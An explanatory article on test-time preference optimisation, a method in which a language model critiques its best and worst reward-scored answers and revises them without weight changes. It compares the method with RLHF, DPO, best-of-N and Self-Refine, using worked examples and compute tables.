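# Test-time preference optimisation: improving a language model's answers by critique and revision without changing its weights

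## What problem does test-time preference optimisation address?

Test-time preference optimisation (TPO) improves a large language model's answers while the model is in use, without changing the model itself. Li, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. For each question, the language model writes several answers and a second model scores them. The language model then explains in words why the best-scoring answer was better than the worst-scoring one, and revises its answer.

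Developers usually get a language model to give answers people prefer by training those preferences into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Test-time preference optimisation (TPO) is a proposed alternative or addition to that training.

### How developers normally fit a model to preferences

A language model starts out as a text predictor. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Li and colleagues cite the paper for reinforcement learning from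 human feedback (RLHF), one of the two training methods they compare TPO with.

RLHF begins with fine-tuning on examples. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The result is a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, which has been trained on good answers but not on comparisons between answers.

Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate network to predict the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$, which stands in for human judgement. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which ties the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ to the gap between their scores:

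$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the gap between two answers' scores is 0, each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. Only gaps between answers to the same prompt are meaningful, so a negative score does not by itself indicate a bad answer.

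Reward models only roughly approximate human preferences. In a cross-validation test, OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors whose data had trained them and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, 72.6%.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is the reward minus a penalty for drifting:

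$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy model with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

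OpenAI's contractors preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

RLHF is also laborious, since it involves training several models and drawing fresh answers from the policy model throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from a known result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has the form

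$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

so that the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible answer, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of answers:

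$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the other answer less probable, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out that weighting, the model's text could degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but like RLHF, it changes the model's weights to produce a preference-trained model.

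### Why act at test time instead

Both methods store one set of preferences in one set of weights, so someone has to train the model again if the preferences change. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) object in *ARGS* that a developer using PPO must repeat the whole training run after altering the reward model, which hinders quick customisation. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that users want different things, and that retraining a model with billions of weights for every configuration of preferences becomes prohibitively expensive. A method that acts at test time, when the model answers a query, can in principle switch to a new reward model on the next query, but it needs extra computation for every answer.

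Users who dislike a model's answers may also be unable to train it, because many models are available to outsiders only through an interface that accepts and returns text. Some test-time methods still work there because they use only prompts. TPO needs only text from the policy model, but it also needs a reward model that the user can run. Li and colleagues tested it on models with public weights, from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families of 2024, so their experiments show that the method works with frozen weights but do not directly test it through a closed interface.

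### Steering, selecting and rewriting

Test-time methods differ in the point at which they step in. Some steer the text token by token as it appears, others choose among finished answers, and others take a finished answer and rewrite it. (A few fit none of these descriptions. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, add random noise to the model's internal signals just before the final layer and shift that noise towards whatever earns a higher reward.)

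ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, steers. At every step it takes the $k$ tokens that the language model rates most probable, lets the reward model score the text so far with each candidate attached, and adds the two ratings:

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

The simplest version appends the token $v$ with the highest sum to the answer, then moves on to the next token. With $w = 0$ this is ordinary generation. Khanov and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, with ten candidates per token and a weight $w$ of 1.5. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with ordinary generation, but the same reward model was used to steer the answers and to score them. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good as the ordinary one in 64.33% of comparisons. Setting $w$ too high made the text less coherent and eventually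 lowered the reward as well.

ARGS has two practical drawbacks. It needs the language model's token probabilities, which a plain text interface does not supply, and it uses a reward model trained only on complete answers to score partial ones.

Selecting is simpler. In best-of-N sampling the policy model writes $N$ complete answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the top scorer:

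$$y_{\mathrm{BoN}} = \underset{y \in \{y^1,\dots,y^N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y)$$

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) classifies this as an "item-level" method and ARGS as a "token-level" one. Best-of-N requires no training, yet Kanai and colleagues cite a proof that, in the limit, it optimises the same reward-minus-drift objective as RLHF. Its weakness is that it generates each answer independently, without using earlier answers to search for a better one, and it can never return anything better than the best of them. Shen and colleagues add that most of the computation goes into text that is discarded.

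Rewriting tries to use those earlier attempts. The model receives a finished answer and a comment on its faults, then writes a new answer based on the comment. This can lead to answers that plain sampling would seldom produce, if the comment is correct and the model can act on it. TPO is a rewriting method, though it also samples and selects answers along the way.

### From Constitutional AI to TPO

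Researchers first used rewriting to make training data. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (April 2022) already contains much of the later method. A model receives written feedback on its first answer and produces $N$ refinements, and a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates the feedback. The last step was to fine-tune a model on the selected refinements. Model size mattered a great deal. On a test task of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time, and none of the smaller ones reached 9%.

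In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let the model write the feedback too. They gave a helpful but not yet harmless assistant prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, then asked it to criticise its reply against a written principle and rewrite the reply accordingly. They drew the principles at random from a list of 16 and had the model revise its reply to each of about 183,000 prompts four times. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions, so the method still improved answers by changing the weights.

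Scores for harmlessness rose with each revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. In the larger models, revisions written without any criticism scored about as well as those written with it. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) removed the training step in *Self-Refine*. They had one model draft an answer, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, then returned the last version. They tested this on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models of early 2023. The gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. The preference score of GPT-4's dialogue replies, for example, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On mathematics problems, the same model's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

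Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases, which left it nothing to correct. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain on mathematics grew to more than 5%. This earlier finding is important for TPO because it suggests that the weak part of self-correction is judging the answer, and that an outside signal can help.

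Test-time preference optimisation takes its vocabulary and some of its prompts from *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Nature*, 2025), which introduced a general tool for improving any text that feeds into a system of language models. One model call evaluates the text, a second suggests changes based on that evaluation, and a third makes them. The tool is modelled on software for training neural networks, but it uses written advice in place of the numerical gradient that gives the direction in which to move each weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor, and how much it explains is disputed.

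TextGrad can improve either a prompt meant for many queries or the answer to a single query. When applied to single answers, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 51% to 55% on a benchmark of hard science questions. It also solved 36% of a set of difficult programming problems, compared with 31% for Reflexion, an earlier self-correction method, and 23% for GPT-4o alone.

TPO keeps TextGrad's prompts for advice and for rewriting but replaces the evaluation prompt. The new prompt contains two of the policy model's own answers, the one with the highest reward score so far (the "chosen" response) and the one with the lowest (the "rejected" response). The model has to explain why the chosen response did better. Li and colleagues call this critique a "textual loss" and the revision instructions drawn from it a "textual gradient".

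The method combines an external reward model, a contrast between a good and a bad answer, and repeated rewriting with new scores each time. Earlier methods had used each of these: Best-of-N relied on a reward model, DPO learned from pairs, and Self-Refine rewrote in rounds. Li and colleagues combined them to find out whether a model with fixed weights could match preference-trained ones, and whether written feedback could do what numerical scores alone do in other test-time methods.

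Their paper uses "alignment" narrowly to mean agreement with a reward model on single answers. They call a model "aligned" if it has had preference training and "unaligned" if it hasn't, as with an SFT model, but these labels don't indicate whether either model is safe. The reward model reflects the preferences of whoever supplied the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" more broadly. Elsewhere in AI safety, alignment usually refers to what a system aims at, including over long tasks and when nobody is checking. TPO doesn't change what the model aims at, since the weights stay the same and the model returns to its original answers without the loop.

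## How does the loop work, step by step?

TPO uses two models. The policy model, $\mathcal{M}$, writes the answers, the critiques and the revision instructions. The reward model, $\mathcal{R}$, gives each finished answer a numerical score. A short program passes text between the two models and keeps a list of every answer and its score, which Li and colleagues call the cache. Before the loop starts, the user sets the width $N$, which is the number of answers the policy model writes at a time, and the depth $D$, which is the number of rounds of revision.

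### The algorithm

For a query $x$, the loop runs as follows.

1. The policy model writes $N$ answers, $v_1, \dots, v_N$, each without reference to the others.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program stores the answers and scores in the cache, $\mathbf{C} = \{(v_i, \mathcal{R}(v_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}$.
3. The program takes the highest-scoring answer in the cache as the chosen response, $v$, and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response, $\hat{v}$.
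4. The policy model compares the two in a written critique: $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{M}(P_{\text{loss}}(x, v, \hat{v}))$.
5. The policy model turns the critique into revision instructions: $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial v = \mathcal{M}(P_{\text{grad}}(\mathcal{L}))$.
6. The policy model follows the instructions $N$ separate times. Each of the $N$ new answers is a fresh sample of $v_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{M}(P_{\text{update}}(\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial v))$.
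7. The reward model scores the new answers, and the program adds them to the cache.

Steps 3 to 7 make up one round. After $D$ rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring answer in the cache, whichever round it came from.

The calculus symbols in steps 4 to 6 all stand for pieces of text. Each $P$ is a prompt template with gaps for the query, the answers or the feedback, and $\mathcal{M}(P)$ is the text the policy model writes in response to the filled-in prompt. The "loss" $\mathcal{L}$ is a few paragraphs of critique, and the "gradient" $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial v$ is usually a numbered list of suggestions.

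If $D$ is zero, steps 3 to 7 never run and the method is best-of-N sampling. TPO needs $N$ to be at least two, because a single answer would be both the best and the worst in the first round, leaving nothing to compare.

### How the scores pick the pair

Li and colleagues illustrate the selection step with the question "What are some of the best universities for studying robotics?" from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test queries. The policy model wrote four answers, which received the following scores.

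| Answer | Reward score | Role in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | −6.5 | rejected response |
| $v_2$ | −5.2 | none |
| $v_3$ | −0.3 | chosen response |
| $v_4$ | −3.5 | none |

All four scores are negative, but only the gaps between them matter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 6.2-point gap between $v_3$ and $v_1$ would mean that a person prefers $v_3$ to $v_1$ about 99.8% of the time, if the reward model's scores were accurate.

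The policy model then wrote a critique explaining that the chosen response lists five universities, while the rejected one mentions only one, with less detail. The suggested revisions were to add information about programmes, professors or facilities, and about student life, job placement rates and industry partnerships.

The loop uses the scores only to rank answers. If the reward model had given $v_3$ a score of 50 instead of −0.3, the critique prompt would have been the same. The two middle answers, $v_2$ and $v_4$, had no influence on the critique. They stay in the cache, but neither can become the chosen or the rejected response later, because the cache already holds a better answer and a worse one. With the usual width of five, three of the first five answers are never used in a critique.

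### The three prompts

Li and colleagues wrote the critique prompt, $P_{\text{loss}}$, themselves. It instructs the policy model to compare a chosen and a rejected response to a user's query, go through the strengths and weaknesses of each step by step, and explain why one was chosen and the other rejected. After these instructions, the prompt gives the query, the rejected response, an instruction to be concise and not answer the query, and the chosen response, in that order.

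The prompt shows the policy model which answer scored higher, but it doesn't include the scores or any reasons for them, because the reward model doesn't produce reasons. The critique is therefore the policy model's own guess at what the reward model scores highly, and it may be wrong. Li and colleagues also wrote a version of the prompt that shows only the best answer. They use it for their revision baseline, a comparison loop that tests whether contrasting two answers helps.

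The other two prompts come unchanged from TextGrad. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed them to work on any text, from computer code to descriptions of molecules, so the prompts call the text being revised "the variable" and briefly describe its role. In TPO that description is "a chosen response".

The prompt for revision instructions, $P_{\text{grad}}$, tells the model that it is the feedback engine of a larger system. The model should offer creative and critical suggestions for changing the text, but it must not write a new version, because the next call does that. If the text is already working well, the model should give no feedback.

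The rewriting prompt, $P_{\text{update}}$, supplies the feedback and asks for an improved text between two marker tags, so that the program can extract it and use it directly. It also warns that the feedback may be noisy and that the model should work out which parts are important and correct, so the policy model can disregard some of the feedback it generated.

The policy model probably sees both earlier answers when it writes the revision, although the formula in step 6 makes it look as if it works from the instructions alone. TextGrad's rewriting prompt contains the current text, the feedback, and the exchange that led to the feedback. In TPO that exchange would be the critique step, which includes both the chosen and the rejected response. In one of the paper's examples, a question about AI tools for 2D animation, the rejected response lists a program called Animaker. The chosen response,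 the critique and the revision instructions don't mention it, but the rewrite includes it with the same one-sentence description as the rejected response. The policy model is unlikely to have reproduced that sentence without seeing it.

Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, object that TPO revises a single candidate and misses the chance to combine the strengths of several. The instructions do concern only the chosen response, and the answers ranked in the middle never appear in any of the three prompts. But Animaker suggests that useful material from the rejected response can end up in the revision, even though no prompt tells the model to look for it there.

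### A worked example: water in the desert

Li and colleagues give several complete examples, including one for the query "How do you get water in the desert?" The chosen response is about 250 words long and covers five methods: digging wells, collecting rainwater, finding springs and oases, desalinating seawater, and catching fog in nets. The rejected response is one sentence long and recommends either digging a hole and waiting for water to collect or gathering morning dew.

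The critique praises the chosen response as comprehensive, detailed and practical, and finds no fault with it. It calls the rejected one oversimplified and adds that its two methods may not work in every desert.

The revision instructions therefore had little to build on. They begin by conceding that the chosen response is already quite comprehensive, then make four suggestions anyway:

- give specific examples or case studies of each method;
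- discuss the limitations of each method, such as the cost of digging wells;
- offer extra tips, for instance on saving water with efficient appliances or recycling systems;
- cite studies or other references.

All four suggestions would add detail, which the critique favours, but they have no other connection to the critique. They would also suit an answer to almost any practical question.

The rewrite keeps every sentence of the chosen response word for word and adds seven new ones. Five give an example of each method: Bedouin wells in the Arabian Peninsula, rainwater harvesting in the Negev, an oasis at Petra, desalination in Saudi Arabia and fog nets in the Atacama. The last two recommend water-efficient appliances, recycling systems and an "integrated approach to water management". The answer grows to about 425 words, roughly 70% longer.

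Li and colleagues say the new answer integrates the suggestions, but it follows only two of the four. It has examples and tips, but no new limitations and no citations. The five examples are new factual claims, and no step of the loop checks facts. The reward model scores the finished text, but it might not penalise a false example.

It's also unclear whether the additions help the person asking. The query could come from someone planning a settlement, who might like to know about Saudi desalination, or from a stranded traveller, who has no use for efficient appliances. The traveller would get more from the advice about dew, which was in the rejected response but isn't in the rewrite. The critique doesn't cover who is asking, so the revision instructions don't either. Li and colleagues don't give the reward scores for this example, so it shows only how the text changes.

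The policy model had to write out the whole answer again to add those seven sentences. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, argue that rewriting the full response at each step makes the search for a better one unstable, because there are so many possible texts. Their own method stores good parts of earlier attempts, such as single sentences of a translation, and builds on those. The search stayed stable in the desert example because the policy model kept the old text and added to it. The algorithm doesn't require this, though, and in the animation example the model regrouped the list of tools under new headings and added prices.

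### Settings and the number of calls

Li and colleagues set $N = 5$ and $D = 2$ for the benchmark tests. They chose two rounds because the first round brought the largest gain, but ran five to see how scores develop over time. They also tried one setting that takes much more compute, with $N = 20$ and $D = 5$.

The policy model samples its text with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. At 0.7, two candidate tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at about 64% and 36%. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total probability. TPO needs some randomness because if the model always picked the most probable token, all $N$ answers would be identical and there would be no best and worst to compare.

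The algorithm calls the policy model to write $N$ answers at the start, then one critique, one set of revision instructions and $N$ new answers in each round. The reward model scores each answer once.

| | Formula | $N=5$, $D=2$ | $N=20$, $D=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | $N(D+1)$ | 15 | 120 |
| Critiques | $D$ | 2 | 5 |
| Sets of revision instructions | $D$ | 2 | 5 |
| All texts from the policy model | $N(D+1)+2D$ | 19 | 130 |
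| Reward scores | $N(D+1)$ | 15 | 120 |
| Stages that must wait for one another | $1+3D$ | 7 | 16 |

Written feedback accounts for 4 of the 19 texts generated at the benchmark setting and 10 of the 130 at the larger setting. Like best-of-N sampling, TPO mostly generates answers. It makes the rewriting call $N$ times per round, whereas TextGrad rewrites a single answer once.

The last row of the table is relevant to how long a user waits for a reply. A computer with enough capacity can generate all the answers in a batch at the same time, so best-of-15 takes about as long as its slowest answer. TPO's steps have to run in order, because the critique depends on the scores, the revision instructions on the critique, and the new answers on the instructions. With two rounds, the policy model has to complete seven writing steps one after another, not counting scoring, before the user sees anything.

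The calls also differ in length. A critique prompt contains the query and two full answers, so it grows with the answers. To make room, Li and colleagues allowed a context of up to 4,096 tokens at test time, compared with 2,048 for their DPO training examples. Counting calls therefore somewhat understates the difference in computation between TPO and plain sampling, and a fair comparison has to measure the computation directly.

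### Why the best score cannot fall

The program only ever adds to the cache. If $\mathbf{C}_t$ is the cache after round $t$, it contains everything that was in $\mathbf{C}_{t-1}$, and so

$$\max_{v \in \mathbf{C}_t} \mathcal{R}(v) \;\ge\; \max_{v \in \mathbf{C}_{t-1}} \mathcal{R}(v), \qquad \min_{v \in \mathbf{C}_t} \mathcal{R}(v) \;\le\; \min_{v \in \mathbf{C}_{t-1}} \mathcal{R}(v).$$

The best score can stay the same or rise, and the worst can stay the same or fall. This holds for any policy model, any reward model and any critique, even a nonsensical one. The average score of the new answers, however, can fall.

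In the robotics example, the first four answers average about −3.9. Suppose the revision instructions were bad and the four rewrites scored −2, −4, −6 and −8. The average would fall to −5, but the best score in the cache would still be $v_3$'s −0.3. If the loop stopped there, the user would receive $v_3$ from the first batch. If it continued, $v_3$ would remain the chosen response and the rewrite that scored −8 would replace $v_1$ as the rejected one.

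TPO can therefore never return an answer that scores lower than the best of its first batch. Self-Refine had no such guarantee because it returned its last version. TPO's guarantee, however, covers only the reward model's score. If the reward model scores a bad answer too highly, the cache keeps that answer, and every later round will use it as the example to follow.

A rising best score is no evidence that the critiques work, because the maximum of a growing collection tends to rise even if each new answer is a random draw. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the average score of each round's new answers, which can fall and did fall for the smallest model they tried, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This average is not the score of the answer a user would receive, which is the highest-scoring one in the cache.

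The chosen and rejected responses come from the whole cache, so the pair stays the same from one round to the next whenever all the new answers score between the current best and worst. The policy model then receives the same critique prompt, and the new critique can differ only because of random sampling. The algorithm doesn't carry earlier critiques or instructions forward, so the prompt doesn't show which advice has already failed. TextGrad has an optional feature that shows the model earlier versions of the text, but Li and colleagues' algorithm doesn't include it.

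### Searching for a context while the weights stay fixed

Li and colleagues describe TPO as a search for the best context. A language model's output probabilities depend on its weights, $\theta$, and on the text in front of it. Training on preferences changes $\theta$, while TPO changes only the text, which Li and colleagues treat as a "contextual parameter" $\phi$. They write the probability of a preferred answer $y_w$ as

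$$p(y_w \mid \phi;\, \theta,\, x).$$

In the desert example, the model is rather unlikely to mention Bedouin wells and Atacama fog nets when given only the original query. Once the prompt also contains a good answer and a request for real-life examples, the model is much more likely to mention them, even though its weights haven't changed. Li and colleagues call this re-allocating probability mass.

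TPO's first round selects its preference pair in the same way that Li and colleagues built the training data for their DPO model. For each query, they sampled five answers from the SFT model, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best and worst as the chosen and rejected responses. DPO then uses the pair to adjust the weights, which affects every later query, whereas TPO puts the pair into a prompt, which helps with that query only. Li and colleagues' conference poster summarises the difference as DPO and RLHF updating $\theta$ and TPO updating $\phi$.

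However, the loop is better described as a search over answers than over contexts $\phi$, which serve to make better answers more likely. In the main text, $\phi$ is the completed rewriting prompt, and the loop produces one such prompt per round. At the benchmark setting, it tries two contexts in all, with five answers from each. It scores only the answers and returns the best one, which may come from the first batch, before any revision instructions existed.

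The comparison with gradient descent also has limits. In ordinary training, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, and a small enough step size $\alpha$ reduces the loss. Revision instructions have no step size, and following them may not raise the score.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how well the gradient analogy holds for a related use of textual gradients. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, improve a general instruction for answering test questions, using feedback on its answers to a set of practice questions. In some runs, they marked those answers against false solutions. A real gradient computed from false labels should push a model in the wrong direction, but they found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three sets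 of questions compared with runs that used the true solutions. There were enough runs to detect a large loss, but they could have missed a small one.

They also replaced the separate feedback and rewriting steps with a single request for a better instruction. In the runs that adopted each new instruction without checking it first, the separate steps did significantly better on only one of the three sets, a collection of logic puzzles. They attribute this to the feedback, which mostly yields general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely anything specific to a question.

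Melcer and colleagues didn't test TPO. They studied instructions that have to work for many questions, whereas TPO rewrites one answer to one query. Still, the four suggestions in the desert example are the same kind of general advice, and the policy model could have made them without knowing which answer the reward model preferred.

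## What changes from one round to the next?

Each round of TPO gives the policy model a new critique to work from, and usually a better answer to start from, so the new answers should score higher than the previous batch. Li and colleagues checked this by running the loop for five rounds, five answers at a time, and plotting the average reward score of each round's new answers. They used prompts from their six test sets, which cover general instructions, conversation, safety and mathematics, and four pairings of models:

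| Policy model | Preference-trained? | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | no | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | no | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | yes | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 | yes | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 |

The policy models all date from 2024. The average score rose in all four pairings, and the first round brought the largest gain. After two rounds, the SFT model's answers scored as high as those of the two preference-trained Llama models without the loop, or higher. (The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the exception, and its scores fell.)

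This is why Li and colleagues stopped at two rounds in their benchmark tests. With five answers at a time, each further round means generating seven more texts in three successive stages. They chose this setting after seeing curves for the same test sets, and choosing that way could make a method look better than it is. It probably didn't here, since the SFT model's scores kept rising after the second round.

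The scores of the loop's final answers also show diminishing returns. On 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant, the SFT model's ordinary answers averaged −4.1. Two rounds with 15 answers in total raised this to −0.6, and five rounds with 120 answers raised it to 0.4. The first 15 answers added 3.5 points, and the other 105 added one more. Some of the 3.5 points come from selection alone.

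### Trading width for depth

Li and colleagues also varied the width on the HH-RLHF prompts, using the SFT model with 5, 10, 15 or 20 answers at a time. Wider searches scored higher, but the benefit levelled off as the width approached 20. A narrower search could catch up by running for more rounds. Three settings reached about the same average score:

| Setting | Answers sampled | All texts from the policy model | Writing stages in sequence |
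|---|---|---|---|
| $N=15$, $D=2$ | 45 | 49 | 7 |
| $N=10$, $D=3$ | 40 | 46 | 10 |
| $N=5$, $D=4$ | 25 | 33 | 13 |

The narrowest setting needs 44% fewer answers than the widest, so revising seems to use computation better than sampling more answers per round, but the user waits through almost twice as many stages. The widest setting might still suit a service with idle processors and users who want quick answers.

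The comparison also somewhat favours the narrow setting, because the curves show the average score of the new answers, while the user receives the best one. If the scores within a batch follow a normal distribution, the best of 15 answers is on average about 1.74 standard deviations above the batch's mean, and the best of five about 1.16. So when two settings have the same average and a similar spread, the one with more answers per batch should return the better answer.

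The same arithmetic may explain why extra width stops helping. Sampling more answers can help later rounds only by supplying a better chosen response and a worse rejected one, and it doesn't raise the average of the first batch. The expected lead of the best answer over the average grows from 1.16 standard deviations with five answers to 1.54 with ten, 1.74 with 15 and 1.87 with 20, so each additional five answers add less.

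TPO also shows the policy model only two answers, however many it has sampled. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that keeps a population of answers and has the model write each new one from a random subset of them. Its experiments suggest that a larger population needs either larger subsets or more rounds, because otherwise good material doesn't spread through the population before the rounds end.

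### Are the answers more stable?

Li and colleagues also report a change in what they call inference stability. They sampled five generations, scored them with the reward model, and took the standard deviation of the scores. Without TPO, the SFT model's scores had a wider spread than those of the preference-trained models. TPO narrowed the spread for both kinds of model, and the SFT model with TPO had a narrower spread than the preference-trained models without it. Li and colleagues conclude that TPO shifts the model's probability towards high-scoring answers and makes unexpected results, such as harmful answers, less likely.

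Selection alone would also narrow the spread. With two rounds of five answers, TPO returns the best of 15, and the best of 15 random draws from a normal distribution varies about 55% as much as a single draw. If the five generations were instead drafts from the same round, they would be more alike because they would all follow the same revision instructions. A comparison with best-of-15 sampling would show whether the critiques reduce the spread more than selection alone does.

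A small spread in scores also doesn't show that the answers are similar or good. Five answers that all score 0.4 have a spread of zero, but they can be copies of one mediocre answer or quite different from each other. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of harmful answer, a model could produce that kind every time and still count as perfectly stable.

### Why later rounds may add less

Li and colleagues don't explain the diminishing returns, so the reasons given here are interpretations. The simplest is that the first critique catches the obvious faults. An answer that names one university is easy to improve by naming four more, but a list of five with details about each is harder to improve. In the desert example, even the first-round critique listed no faults in the chosen response.

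The chosen response may also be close to the best the policy model can write. It was already the top scorer in its batch, and each successful rewrite raises the score the next one has to beat. The loop gives the model no new knowledge, so at some point only luck or padding can raise the score.

A third possible reason, specific to TPO, is that the rejected response often dates from the first batch, since only a rewrite with an even lower score can replace it. By the third round of the robotics example, the chosen response might cover laboratories, professors and job placement, but the critique would still be about why five universities are better than one. Drawing the rejected response only from the latest round would be an easy way to test this.

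### What happens in longer loops

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tracked revision over more than five rounds. None of those below tested TPO, and most of their loops have no reward model, but they show what tends to happen when a model keeps rewriting.

Often the text stops changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times in a row. They measured how much each revision changed, as the number of character edits divided by the length of the text. At the model's default temperature, the average change $\Delta_t$ followed

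$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923\,t} + 0.0070,$$

where $t$ is zero for the first revision. The first revision changed about 6.5% of the text and the fourth about 1%, after which the changes approached a floor of 0.7%. At some point in the ten revisions, 94% of the abstracts came back exactly as they were, yet only 56% did so in the last revision. Small random edits had started up again in some of them.

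A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the tenth version to both the original and the first revision for all ten abstracts it compared. The comparison didn't include the third or fourth version, so the later revisions may not have improved the abstracts further. The prompt also told GPT-5.5 to keep every claim and number, which limits how much a text can change. TPO has no such restriction, so its text may take longer to stop changing.

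A text can also settle before it is good. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call attractors, sets of answers that a method is unlikely to leave once it has entered them. They ran three revision methods with three models on three sets of mathematics and game problems, for up to 60 successive states. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor by the fourth state, after three revisions.

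On average, about 45% of runs got stuck with Self-Refine, which revises one answer at a time, and about 73% with recursive self-aggregation, which works on 12 answers at once. Sampling many answers per round, as TPO does, therefore doesn't protect against getting stuck. Some runs got stuck on only wrong answers even though another run with the same model had found the right one. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping these cases would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. Switching between two language models during a run reduced the share of runs that got stuck by an average of 21.2 percentage points.

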